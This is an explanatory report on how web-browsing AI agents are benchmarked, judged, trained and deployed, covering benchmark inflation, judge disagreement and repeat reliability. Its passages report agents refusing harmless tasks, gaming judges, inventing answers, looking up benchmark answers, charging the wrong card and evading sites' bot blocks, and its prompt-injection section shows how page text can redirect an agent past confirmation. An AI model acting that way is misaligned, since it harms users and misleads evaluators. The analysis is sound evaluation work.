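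ClawBench also has a second set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms. In this set, a program checks whether the agent sent the right type of final request, and an LLM judge separately decides whether the contents matched the instruction. The first set combined these two questions. In May 2026, the public leaderboard of Zhang and colleagues had one entry for the second set, a model listed as Owl Alpha. It sent the right type of request in 63 tasks, but the judge confirmed the contents in only 24 of them. A test that checked only the request type would therefore have reported a success rate of 48% instead of 18%. The entry predates the leading models of late 2026, so neither set shows how those models perform.

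### Real users change their instructions

Both ClawBench and BrowserArena give the agent a whole task at the start, but people often work out what they want as they browse. For *RealWebAssist*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, Ye, Shi and colleagues recorded ten students in the US during 40-minute sessions. The students had open-ended goals, such as buying an outfit for a formal event, and gave spoken instructions to an experimenter who operated the computer. The recordings contain 1,885 instructions across 107 tasks and 66 websites.

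Many instructions make sense only in context. In one example, the user asks for the cheapest item, then for its reviews, and then says to go back and select the one to the right. The agent has to remember which item the user was looking at two instructions earlier. Users also changed their minds after reading reviews and began giving shorter instructions for similar tasks. One user explained each click when choosing dates for a flight, then gave a single short instruction to set the dates for a hotel.

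The researchers tested models on the recorded screenshots. At each step the model had to point to a place on the page, and a task counted as a success only if the model got every instruction right. Tasks average about 18 instructions, so a model that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would complete about 16% of tasks of that length. Ye and colleagues report that the best models they tested struggled to understand what users meant and to find the matching element.

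The test is strict, because a model can't recover from a mistake on a recorded page. It also leaves out CAPTCHAs, slow pages and everything else that depends on a live site. In ordinary use, a person who gives instructions one at a time can correct the agent after each one. The participants in these sessions also made the important decisions themselves, including whether to buy.

### Malicious page text and user confirmations

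Anyone who can post a review, comment or advert on a live website can show text to an agent. If the text contains instructions, such as "send this order to the address below", the agent may follow them. This is called prompt injection. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page in the same input, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's instructions from anyone else's. The hidden pop-up text that Kerboua and colleagues tested was one such attack. A successful attack can do real damage if the agent is logged in to the user's accounts.

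Vendors therefore add safeguards beyond the model itself. OpenAI, for example, designed Operator to ask for the user's approval before significant actions, such as placing an order or sending an email. This helps because malicious text on a page may cause the model to attempt an order, but only the user can approve it.

How well confirmation protects the user depends on whether the model or the harness triggers it. If the model does, the same text that causes it to place an order may also cause it to skip confirmation. A harness rule that always stops certain kinds of request is safer, but the harness then has to detect those requests on thousands of different sites. Some harmful actions also look routine. For example, an agent can leak private information by opening a web address that contains it, without submitting a form. Users who have to approve every click will also soon stop reading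 the confirmation messages.

Confirmation requests also complicate ClawBench's finding about the last step. An agent that stops at "Place order" to ask the user is doing what its vendor intended, but in an unattended test nobody answers and the run fails. Zhang and colleagues mention that some agents refused harmless tasks because of safety policies. A count of the last stage each run reached doesn't show whether an agent stopped to ask or gave up. It would be fairer to answer the agent's question and check whether it then completes the order.

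### Sites that refuse agents

A site's owner may not want AI agents on the site, even when users send them. The clearest example is Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. Much of the dispute is over Perplexity's decision not to identify the assistant as an AI agent when it visits Amazon's site. Identifying it would have let Amazon block it.

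In a letter dated 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyers told Perplexity to keep Comet's agents out of Amazon's store (Kaba, *Demand to Cease and Desist*, 2025). Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. On 9 March 2026 a district judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She relied on an earlier case in which a company had kept acting on Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. The appeals court suspended her order while it considered the case.

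On 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that it is the user who "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and send back instructions, but they don't communicate with Amazon's servers directly. In the Facebook case, the court had assumed that the company gained access and had mostly discussed permission. Smith also warned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping the assistant.

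The ruling covers only how Comet worked, on the evidence before the court, and leaves open other legal claims and other designs. For example, the court didn't decide how the law treats agents that use a browser on the vendor's own servers, where the vendor's computers do contact the site. The court also stated that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms of service its customers accept. On 10 September, the court turned down a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

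Amazon then relied more on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, which it accused of misleading the appeals court. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them.

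Amazon showed a pop-up to people who sent Muse to its site, warning that an unauthorised AI agent was violating conditions they had accepted as customers. An agent may treat this as an ordinary notice and close it, but better clicking or planning will not make the visit acceptable to Amazon. The agent should stop, tell the user that the site refuses it, and leave the purchase to them.

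## Why benchmark scores and demonstrations differ from everyday reliability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring them. Its results depend on where the tasks run, who or what judges success, and how many attempts the agent gets. For example, when Amazon blocks an assistant, the assistant fails every time someone uses it to shop there. A benchmark can count that block as a failure, drop the task from the score, or run on a copy of the shop where the block never happens.

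### Where the test takes place

| Setting | Examples | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded pages | Mind2Web | Whether the agent picks the right next action on a realistic page | Whether it can recover from a mistake or succeed by another route |
| Self-hosted copies | WebArena, REAL | Whether it completes a whole task, including an order, from the same starting point each time | How it copes with bot checks, real logins and redesigned pages |
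| Live websites | WebVoyager, Online-Mind2Web | Whether it worked on the real web on the day of the test | Whether it would get the same result under identical conditions |

A recorded page can respond only to actions that somebody took during the recording. If that person typed "light green" into the search box, the recording has no next page for an agent that uses the colour filter instead.

Self-hosted copies respond to a much wider range of actions. *REAL*, by Garg, Caples and colleagues, describes 112 tasks on copies of 11 commercial services, including Amazon, Airbnb and Gmail. The copies keep prices, stock and the date fixed. The agent starts logged in and never meets a CAPTCHA. Researchers can also switch on slow responses or a failed booking, which they can't do on somebody else's live site.

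Agents fail even when the obstacles of the live web are absent. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) uses 20 self-hosted sites, nine adapted from open-source applications and eleven built with AI assistance. One agent declared a task impossible without opening the discussion that the task was about. Another failed to open a budget file and never sent the message that the task required.

Benchmark tasks on live sites go out of date. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web and found that 47% no longer worked or had an outdated reference solution. Scores can also drift as sites change, so *RMSWeb* (2026) compares only models that its researchers ran in the same period.

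Some researchers drop benchmark tasks when the site blocks the agent. *FocusMem* (2026) cuts Online-Mind2Web from 300 tasks to 266 and WebVoyager from 643 to 598, because of problems such as unreachable sites, login pages and CAPTCHAs. An agent that completes 240 tasks would score 80% on the full Online-Mind2Web set and about 90% on the reduced one. Dropping these tasks is reasonable for comparing models, but users still run into sites that block agents.

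### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

The oldest scoring method, which Mind2Web uses, compares the agent's actions with a recorded human sequence, so an agent can fail even if its own actions would have completed the task.

A second method checks the final state, regardless of the steps the agent took. REAL compares the data the site stores in the browser before and after the run, and every condition set for the task must match exactly. A match is strong evidence that an order exists, but such checks can reject valid solutions. For *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), two researchers reviewed runs on OSWorld-Verified, a set of desktop tasks scored by scripts. Neither found a run that the scripts had wrongly passed, but one found 37 wrongly failed runs and the other found 35. In one of these runs, the agent typed commands, although the script was written for an agent using the visible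 interface.

Scoring rules can distort benchmark results for web agents. In a sample of WebArena runs by Claude 3.7, the official rules counted 30.8% as successful, while human experts counted 55.1%. A check of the website's final state can also miss a harmful extra action if nobody wrote a condition for it.

Evaluators mostly rely on people or LLM judges to score agents on live websites. The judge that came with WebVoyager is given the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not its list of actions, so it can accept an answer that the agent made up. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that this judge passed at least 45% of the runs that people had marked as failures, and that WebJudge, a newer judge, passed at least 22%. If an agent completes 60% of its tasks and the judge recognises every success, those error rates would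 raise its score to 78% with WebVoyager's judge and 69% with WebJudge.

Rosset and colleagues, from Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase, built a judge that brings false passes close to zero. It gives one score for process, meaning how well the agent worked, and a separate verdict on outcome, meaning whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right pot but can't log in because it has no password can get full marks for process and still fail on outcome. A single percentage doesn't show this difference. Users need the task done, though developers may care more about the process score.

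Better evidence also helps a judge. The judge in *WebRetriever* (2026) examines the requests the browser sent, which can confirm that a filter took effect. It agreed with people on 97% of runs from three agents, compared with 87% for WebJudge. However, it also used a newer model, as did the judge Rosset and colleagues built, so the extra evidence may not account for the whole improvement.

### How WebVoyager's scores became inflated

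By early 2025 OpenAI and the company Browser Use had both reported success rates close to 90% on the WebVoyager benchmark. Its 643 tasks cover only 15 websites, and a language model wrote many of them by modifying tasks from Mind2Web. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy. They built a simple agent that searched Google, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there, without doing anything else on the site. It completed 51% of a sample of 100 tasks.

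For *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), Akkil, Allaham and colleagues checked all 643 tasks by hand and found more problems. About 15% asked for facts that might already be in a model's training data or were easy to look up, such as the men's 100-metre world record. More than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed, and researchers had moved them forward by different amounts. Some tasks used the word "book" when the evaluators only wanted the agent to find a hotel. Agents could also switch to another website. Many published studies didn't state which country their agents had browsed from.

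The automated judge also inflated the scores. Using GPT-4o, it agreed with people on about 74% of runs, and Xue and colleagues attribute many of its false passes to final answers that the agent made up.

Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites. They kept 167 tasks from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from a related live test and wrote 75 for popular sites. They excluded ambiguous tasks, tasks that no longer worked and sites with strong protection against bots. They classed tasks by how many steps a person needed, which gave 83 easy tasks (up to 5 steps), 143 medium (6 to 10) and 74 hard (at least 11). The Google agent completed only 22% of a sample of 100 tasks, including about half of the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones.

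Xue and colleagues then ran six agents. They started each task on the named site and told the agents not to use Google. At least two people judged every run, and a third settled disagreements.

| Agent | Reported on WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Operator | 87% | 61.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | none listed | 56.3% |
| SeeAct | none listed | 30.7% |
| Browser Use | close to 90% | 30.0% |
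| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | none listed | 29.0% |
| Agent-E | 73.1% | 28.0% |

Browser Use's score fell by about 60 points, Agent-E's by 45 and Operator's by 26. Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, an agent from early 2024. Even the stronger agents had trouble with longer tasks. Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 90.4% of the easy tasks but only 32.4% of the hard ones. Errors with filters and sorting made up 57.7% of Operator's failures. On the tasks it completed, Operator used 2.6 times as many steps as a person.

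Both the tasks and the judging changed, so the fall can't be attributed to WebVoyager's judge alone. A study by Akkil and colleagues partly separates the two effects. They repaired WebVoyager's tasks, required agents to stay on the named site and had people judge the results. Operator scored 68.6% on this corrected version, a drop of about 18 points compared with the full fall of 26, although the corrected version also left out some of the easiest tasks.

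Human judging is slow, so Xue and colleagues also created WebJudge to automate it. WebJudge lists the task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and uses these and the list of actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. With OpenAI's o4-mini as its model, its verdicts matched human ones on 85.7% of runs, which leaves about 43 disagreements in 300 tasks. Wrong passes and wrong failures partly cancelled out, so its overall success rates were closer to the human ones, differing by 3.8 percentage points on average.

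### From 61% to 97%

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots. Browser Use then reported 97% for its cloud agent. But the best score on *Online Mind2Web*, Princeton University's public leaderboard for the same test, is 42.3%, for GPT-5.

The Princeton table is from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models under common conditions. It covers 2025 models, and its maintainers have paused updates, so it doesn't show what current models can do. But it includes several models with two different harnesses, so readers can see the effect of each harness. In *The Benchmark Behind the Benchmark*, Browser Use co-founder Zunic similarly compares judges by having 11 LLMs grade each of 104 finished runs.

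| What changed | What stayed the same | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: Gemini 2.0 Flash or GPT-5 | SeeAct harness and tasks | 26.7% | 42.3% |
| Harness: Browser-Use or SeeAct | GPT-5 and tasks | 32.0% | 42.3% |
| Judge: strictest or most lenient | The finished runs | 62.5% | 83.7% |

Changing the judge had the largest effect of the three, although every judge scored the same agent behaviour. The 11 judges unanimously passed 48 of the runs and failed nine, but disagreed on the other 47. In one disputed run, the agent had to open a recommended page and report how many followers one of its top contributors had. The recommendations required a login, so the agent used another page and correctly reported 227 followers. Five judges passed the run and six failed it.

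These differences come from separate tests and can't be added together. The better harness also depends on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did slightly better with Browser-Use than with SeeAct, while GPT-5 did better with SeeAct. Each Princeton score comes from one run of 300 tasks, so a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 3 points. The order of the top few entries is therefore unreliable.

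Müller's *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* explains how Browser Use reached 97% on the Online-Mind2Web test. The company had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly test and rewrite the harness. It also replaced the judge, because its browser agent now writes code and extracts data in ways that screenshots don't show. That reason is sensible, but the new judge departs from the test's official rules. OSU NLP's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard*, run by the test's creators, tells evaluators to use WebJudge with o4-mini and leave out the agent's final answer, since it may contain invented facts. The instructions in Browser Use's repository, *Online-Mind2Web*, tell the judge to grade that answer and accept "not found" if the agent searched thoroughly.

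Browser Use kept all 300 tasks and published its results and verdicts, so outsiders can check them. Müller says OpenAI published neither its judge nor its results for individual tasks. An automated search for a better harness can tailor the harness to the tasks used in the search. Müller says Browser Use rejected changes that did this and saw improvements on older tasks that the search had never used.

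The same agent can get very different scores depending on whether it is graded by humans or by WebJudge, an automated judge. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, lists an agent called Navigator at 78.7% with human judges and 64.7% with WebJudge. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. Claude 4.0 scores higher than Claude 4.5 with human judges (61.0% to 55.0%) but lower with WebJudge (47.7% to 59.3%). Scores from different sources aren't fully comparable even when they all come from human judges.

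Several tempting comparisons are therefore invalid:

- **GPT-5 at 42.3% and GPT-5.4 at 92.8%.** The harness and the date changed along with the model, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its judge.
- **GPT-5.4 at 92.8% and Browser Use at 97%.** A gap of 4 points shows little when the choice of judge can move a score by 21.
- **Operator at 61.3% and Browser Use at 97%.** People judged the first result and Browser Use's own LLM judge decided the second.
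- **Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 41.1% and 71.8% on REAL.** Both figures appear in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, under two slightly different names for what seems to be the same model with extended reasoning. Without knowing the harness and tasks behind each entry, nobody can treat the difference as progress.

In the original REAL results, the best model with the standard harness scored 41.1%, while people given up to three minutes per task completed 96.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 74.7% on the later list.

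Agents have improved since early 2025. Navigator's human-judged 78.7% is well above Operator's 61.3%, and the gains on Odysseys show that recent agents can handle much longer tasks. But no single percentage measures how well a model uses the web. OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.4, for example, also include 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, another browser test.

An agent may also get a high score by taking a shortcut. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) examined logs from the 21,730 runs in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), which cover web use, coding, science and customer service. Some agents had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of doing the task. In simulated flight bookings, some had charged the wrong credit card, which would be a serious error for a real customer.

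### Another attempt at the same task

Most benchmark scores show how often an agent succeeds on one attempt at a task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many studies report only this figure, too often from a single run. Measuring whether an agent succeeds consistently requires several attempts at each task.

The compounding formula for steps also works for attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that all k attempts succeed is qᵏ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. With a 90% success rate and five attempts, the first is about 59% and the second is 99.999%.

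Researchers call these measures pass^k (all k attempts succeed) and pass@k (at least one does). They usually estimate them from a larger number of runs. If an agent passes a task c times in n runs, the share of possible sets of k runs in which every run passed is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. An agent that passes four of five runs has 6 all-successful pairs out of 10, so its pass^2 for that task is 60%. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

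The best data on repeated runs of a browser agent come from Zunic, who ran GPT-5.5 five times on 106 tasks with the same harness and settings. The agent completed about 89 tasks, or 84%, in each run. It completed 64 tasks every time, two tasks never, and the other 40 in some runs but not others. If it had an independent 84% chance of completing each task on each attempt, it would have completed about 44 tasks all five times instead of 64. Attempts at the same task are therefore correlated.

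Benchmark scores differ from everyday reliability mainly because some tasks are easier for the agent than others. Two agents that both score 90% can differ greatly in reliability. If the first has a 90% chance of completing each task, it will complete about 59% of the tasks five times in a row. If the second always completes nine tasks in ten and never completes the tenth, it will complete 90% of them five times in a row. Retrying a failed task usually works with the first agent and never with the second, though the second agent's user can learn which tasks to avoid. Repeated attempts can also all fail because the model misreads the same detail every time, or because a site blocks the agent for an afternoon.

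*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks that includes some web use. The third column shows what three attempts would give if they were independent and all tasks were equally hard.

| Model | One attempt | Three out of three, expected | Three out of three, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
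| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% |

Requiring an agent to succeed on every repeat of a task still lowers its success rate a lot, though less than the simple formula predicts. In a test with ten attempts per task, the GPT-5 agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% all ten times.

Removing the randomness in how a model chooses its words didn't reliably help. It raised the rate of success in all three attempts from 12.5% to 18.0% for one small model but lowered it from 22.2% to 16.6% for another. Claude's rate fell from 61.2% to 55.7% when the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen. Clearer instructions helped more, raising GPT-5's rate from 45.4% to 57.6%, but the researchers wrote them using the scoring program's criteria, which an ordinary user doesn't have.

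A user often repeats a type of task with different details, such as filing a new expense claim each week. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tests this on the business platform ServiceNow. A web agent using GPT-5.4 completed 69.4% of individual tasks. But when it had to complete all of several versions of the same type of task, its success rate fell to 15.2% for the largest groups. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 62.1% to 12.1%.

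HAL and REAL provide limited evidence of how consistently an agent completes the same task over repeated runs. HAL's table for Online-Mind2Web has one run per entry, and REAL's published scores give success per attempt. REAL would be well suited to testing consistency because its sites stay the same, so any variation would come from the agent.

The HAL team has measured how consistently agents perform over repeated runs on other benchmarks. Its *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, at Princeton University, covers GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. For a task with success rate p, the outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores only 0.64. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score should be read alongside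 the success rate. Accuracy has risen faster than reliability overall, and on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Neither benchmark is mainly about operating websites, so these results are only indirect evidence about browser agents.

### What a demonstration selects

A demonstration shows that an agent can do something at least once. The person making it can choose the site, the wording of the request and when to start, then pick the best recording from several attempts.

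Showing only the best of several attempts can make an agent look much more reliable than it is. In tests by Akkil and colleagues, Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% of those on Booking.com. If an agent has a 35% chance of completing a particular hotel search and each attempt is independent, five attempts would produce at least one successful recording 88% of the time. A user who saw that recording and tried the same search once would probably fail. A demonstrator could also avoid the need for repeated attempts by choosing Apple's site.

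The maker of a demonstration can reword the request until the agent handles it well, and viewers see only the final version. GPT-5's gain from clearer instructions suggests how much this could help. The demonstration can also begin after the login page, with the cookie notice closed and the user's address saved.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.4 includes a video of the model sending emails and scheduling an event, with a note that the video is not sped up. Viewers can see how long the task took, but not how many attempts came before the recording. A demonstration is better evidence if its maker states the number of attempts and lets somebody else choose the task. OpenAI's ten-attempt trials of Operator in 2025 came closer to this.

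Customer testimonials can have similar problems. In the GPT-5.4 announcement, one customer reports a 95% success rate on the first attempt and 100% within three, across about 30,000 portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations. That is far more sites than any benchmark in this area covers, but OpenAI chose the testimonial, and the portals all serve a narrow purpose. The 100% is also a pass@3 figure, which suits looking up a tax bill if the software can detect a failed attempt. It would be much less reassuring for payments, because a second attempt might pay the bill twice.

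### A 97% score in daily use

Even if an agent really had a 97% chance of completing each task, regular users would notice failures. Someone who gave it ten independent tasks a day would see at least one failure on about one day in four, and about two failures a week.

Everyday tasks can also be harder than those in Online-Mind2Web, which names the starting site and excludes sites with strong bot protection. Its tasks have been checked for ambiguity, while a user may make a vague request such as "find me something nice for Saturday". Its tasks are also fairly short. In *OpenWebRL* (2026), an agent using Qwen3-VL-235B averaged 11.5 steps on the Online-Mind2Web tasks it completed and 8.0 on those it completed in WebVoyager. Purchases and applications bring the problems that ClawBench exposed, including logins, rejected forms and final submissions.

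An agent with a high benchmark score can still frustrate its user. In an invented example, 70% of a person's tasks resemble those in the benchmark, and the agent completes 97% of these but only a third of the rest. Its overall success rate is 78%, so it fails more than one task in five.

A high score on everyday consumer sites may carry over poorly to specialised work. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* lists a healthcare test built by a Stanford laboratory with Stanford Healthcare. Its best entries, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both using Browser Use's software, scored 51.9%. This isn't directly comparable with the 97%, which came from different models and a different harness.

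ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, scored 70.9% on Online-Mind2Web in its agent mode. In March 2026, however, the AI news site The Decoder wrote that computer use in ChatGPT's agent mode had "worked unreliably and was rarely used". That is one outlet's judgement, and newer models have replaced those agents.

The remaining failures matter more when the user can't recognise them. If the agent reports that it couldn't open the shop's website, the user loses a few minutes. If it reports success after putting the wrong pot in the basket, the user has to check every basket to find the few that are wrong, which uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

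## Training on real pages, and replacing clicks with code

Developers have two general responses to these failures. They can let a model practise on real websites until it makes fewer mistakes, or let it send commands to a site in code so that it has fewer pages to read and controls to operate.

### Practising on live websites

*OpenWebRL*, by researchers at the University of Illinois and Microsoft, uses reinforcement learning on live websites to train Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that works from screenshots.

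The tasks came from WebGym, a collection of 292,000 tasks. The researchers removed those that overlapped with their tests, those on unstable sites and near-duplicates, which left about 2,200. Before practising on these, the small model learned to imitate 412 successful trajectories from a much larger Qwen model, which had attempted similar tasks four times each.

Each practice run, or rollout, then works like this:

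1. The harness opens the starting page in an isolated browser. It gives the model the latest screenshot, the model's own earlier reasoning, and a short text report on what each earlier action changed.
2. The model reasons and calls one or more of 13 tools, such as click, scroll or switch tab. One tool, "done", ends the run and delivers the answer.
3. The harness stops any run that reaches 15 steps, or 30 in a later stage of training.
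4. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, reads the task, the answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots, and passes or fails the run.
5. After five attempts at the same task, the training program compares their rewards and adjusts the model.

A successful run earns a reward of 1 and an unsuccessful one earns 0. A run that ends because of repeated badly formed commands earns −1. The program then calculates how much better or worse than its group each attempt i was:

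Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If two of the five attempts succeed, the average is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49. Each success gets +1.22 and each failure gets −0.82. The program applies each attempt's number to everything the model wrote at every step of that attempt.

This is a crude way to assign credit. If an agent finds the right pot in eleven good steps and then picks the wrong colour, training discourages all twelve. Training should eventually favour the good steps, because they also occur in successful runs, but this takes more attempts as tasks get longer. *TRACE* (2026) instead estimates credit for each turn. OpenWebRL also discards any task on which all five attempts earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from tasks it always fails.

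The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after training. DeepShop is a set of 150 shopping tasks with several requirements each.

| Model | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | DeepShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | 52.6 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| After imitation | 60.2 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 67.0 | 64.0 |
| The larger model it imitated | 66.4 | 63.7 | 56.7 |

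The small model outperformed its teacher on all three tests, so it must have learned something from practice that was not in the demonstrations. Imitation training made that practice more effective. On the hard tasks in Online-Mind2Web, reinforcement learning added 22.3 points to the imitation-trained model but only 2.3 to the untrained one. The average run also fell from 14.0 steps to 8.9.

The 67% isn't comparable with most other Online-Mind2Web scores because it comes from a different judging procedure than WebJudge. The tests also ran through a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs. The harness accounts for part of the result too. In a version trained with 15-step runs, removing the model's earlier reasoning from its input cut the score from 65.0% to 41.3%.

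The quality of the judge limits how well training works. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 as the judge with an untrained 8-billion-parameter model, rewards rose but success on the test tasks fell, because the agent had learned to satisfy the judge rather than complete the tasks. A judge of the same size trained on GPT-4.1's verdicts worked about as well as GPT-4.1.

Practice on live sites also works better for lookups than for tasks that change something on the site, since five attempts at a purchase could place five orders. A training program could block the final request, as ClawBench does, but then the agent would never see how a site responds to a submission.

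### What 100 failures show about training

The OpenWebRL researchers read 100 failed trajectories and put each into one of four groups.

| Cause | Failed runs | What training could improve | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and environment | 51 | Recognising a block early and reporting it | A site that refuses the agent or doesn't load |
| Planning, constraint tracking and missing knowledge | 27 | Checking every requirement before answering | A requirement the user never stated |
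| Grounding and interaction | 13 | Hitting small controls, noticing that a filter didn't apply | A harness that hides the result of an action |
| Task or judging faults | 9 | Very little | Ambiguous tasks and wrong verdicts |

In the largest group of failures, the agent usually had a reasonable plan but met a CAPTCHA, an access restriction or a page that wouldn't load. OpenWebRL's reward does little to improve the agent's behaviour in these cases, because an agent that correctly reports a block gets a reward of 0, the same as one that invents an answer. If one attempt in five gets past the block, training reinforces whatever that attempt did, which might include evading a check the site's owner put there on purpose. Rewarding accurate reports of failure would be better, though the judge would have to confirm that the block was real.

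More practice should help most with planning and constraint tracking. In one failed run that shows the typical error, the task was to find the closest five-star dentist to the postcode 98011. The agent typed only "dentist", and the site showed results for Quincy, a different town in the same state. The agent applied the five-star filter, treated Quincy as part of the 98011 area, and named a dentist 0.2 miles from the wrong place. Every click was accurate, but a reward of 0 discourages the whole run without identifying the missing postcode, so the model has to learn the cause by comparing many attempts.

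Some of the grounding errors have a simpler remedy than training. The researchers found that these errors were more likely when the model sent several actions before it received a new screenshot, so a harness could require one after any action that changes a filter.

This breakdown covers only one agent and one set of tasks. The runs came from several stages of OpenWebRL's training, all on Online-Mind2Web and without the service that solves CAPTCHAs. With that service, there would probably be fewer access failures. Excluding access failures, planning and constraint tracking account for 27 of the remaining 49. Still, access caused half the failures even though the benchmark leaves out sites with strong bot protection.

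### Avoiding the visual page

An agent that calls a site's API sends a request to a fixed address and gets structured data back, such as a list of products with their prices. It doesn't have to read a page or find a button, but it needs documentation and often a key or login.

Running code in the page needs no preparation by the site's owner. The model writes a script that the harness runs in the open page or uses to control the browser. The script can collect every price in a list in one step. The harnesses that sharply raised scores on Odysseys work this way. But a script that looks for a price in a particular container stops working when the site moves the price.

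*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues for using APIs, based on tests of GPT-4o on WebArena. One task was to count a user's commits, or saved changes, in a GitLab project. The browsing agent scrolled through other people's commits until it ran out of its 15 steps, then answered zero. The API agent needed three lines of code. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents that only browsed, only used APIs, or could do both.

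| Site | Browsing | APIs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 12.8 | 43.9 | 44.4 |
| Map | 20.2 | 45.4 | 45.9 |
| Shop | 10.2 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| Shop administration | 22.0 | 20.3 | 41.2 |
| Forum | 10.4 | 18.9 | 51.9 |
| Several sites | 10.4 | 8.3 | 16.7 |
| All tasks | 14.8 | 29.2 | 38.9 |

APIs helped most where they covered most of what the site could do. The forum's API had no way to vote on a post until the researchers wrote one, along with 12 other functions, so the forum scores are higher than an agent would achieve with the original API. In a sample of 100 tasks, APIs alone could not solve half. Tasks across several sites stayed difficult even with both methods.

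### Newer comparisons on the same tasks

In *The Tool Illusion*, Lou, Peng and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models on WebArena's single-site tasks. Human-written APIs raised GPT-5's score from 36.5% to 49.9% and GPT-5-mini's from 19.3% to 38.9%. But GPT-5 reached 52.9% without these APIs in another harness, where it clicked through pages using screenshots and the DOM. A better browser harness can therefore improve scores as much as an API.

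Lou and colleagues also tested tools that a language model had written by recording useful sequences of clicks. The tools reliably helped only models weaker than the one that wrote them. With tools written by GPT-5-mini, the weaker GPT-5-nano's score rose from 24.4% to 28.6%, while the stronger GPT-5's fell from 52.9% to 50.9%. Agents generally used more tokens with the tools, and the agent with the largest library, which averaged 437 APIs per site, also took more steps because it had to search for the right one.

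*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* compares three kinds of agent on 729 tasks on business platforms. The first used a browser, the second wrote its own API requests in a terminal, and the third chose from ready-made tools. The table gives success rates and the average cost per task.

| Model | Browser | Own API requests | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% ($3.29) | 72.7% ($0.56) | 32.9% ($0.51) |
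| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9% ($3.97) | 78.7% ($1.22) | 39.2% ($0.58) |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% ($0.43) | 73.5% ($0.19) | 38.8% ($0.23) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9% ($0.69) | 77.5% ($0.09) | 37.1% ($0.11) |

For three of the four models, code saved money without making the agent more successful. These tasks are short and each stays on one platform, so they don't show whether code would work better than clicking on long ones.

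The ready-made tools did badly because they lacked functions the tasks required. An agent asked to order an iPad found it in the catalogue but had no tool for ordering, so it filed a support ticket instead. Agents given 83 narrow tools on ServiceNow had success rates below 20%, while agents given seven general tools on another platform had rates of 56% to about 69%.

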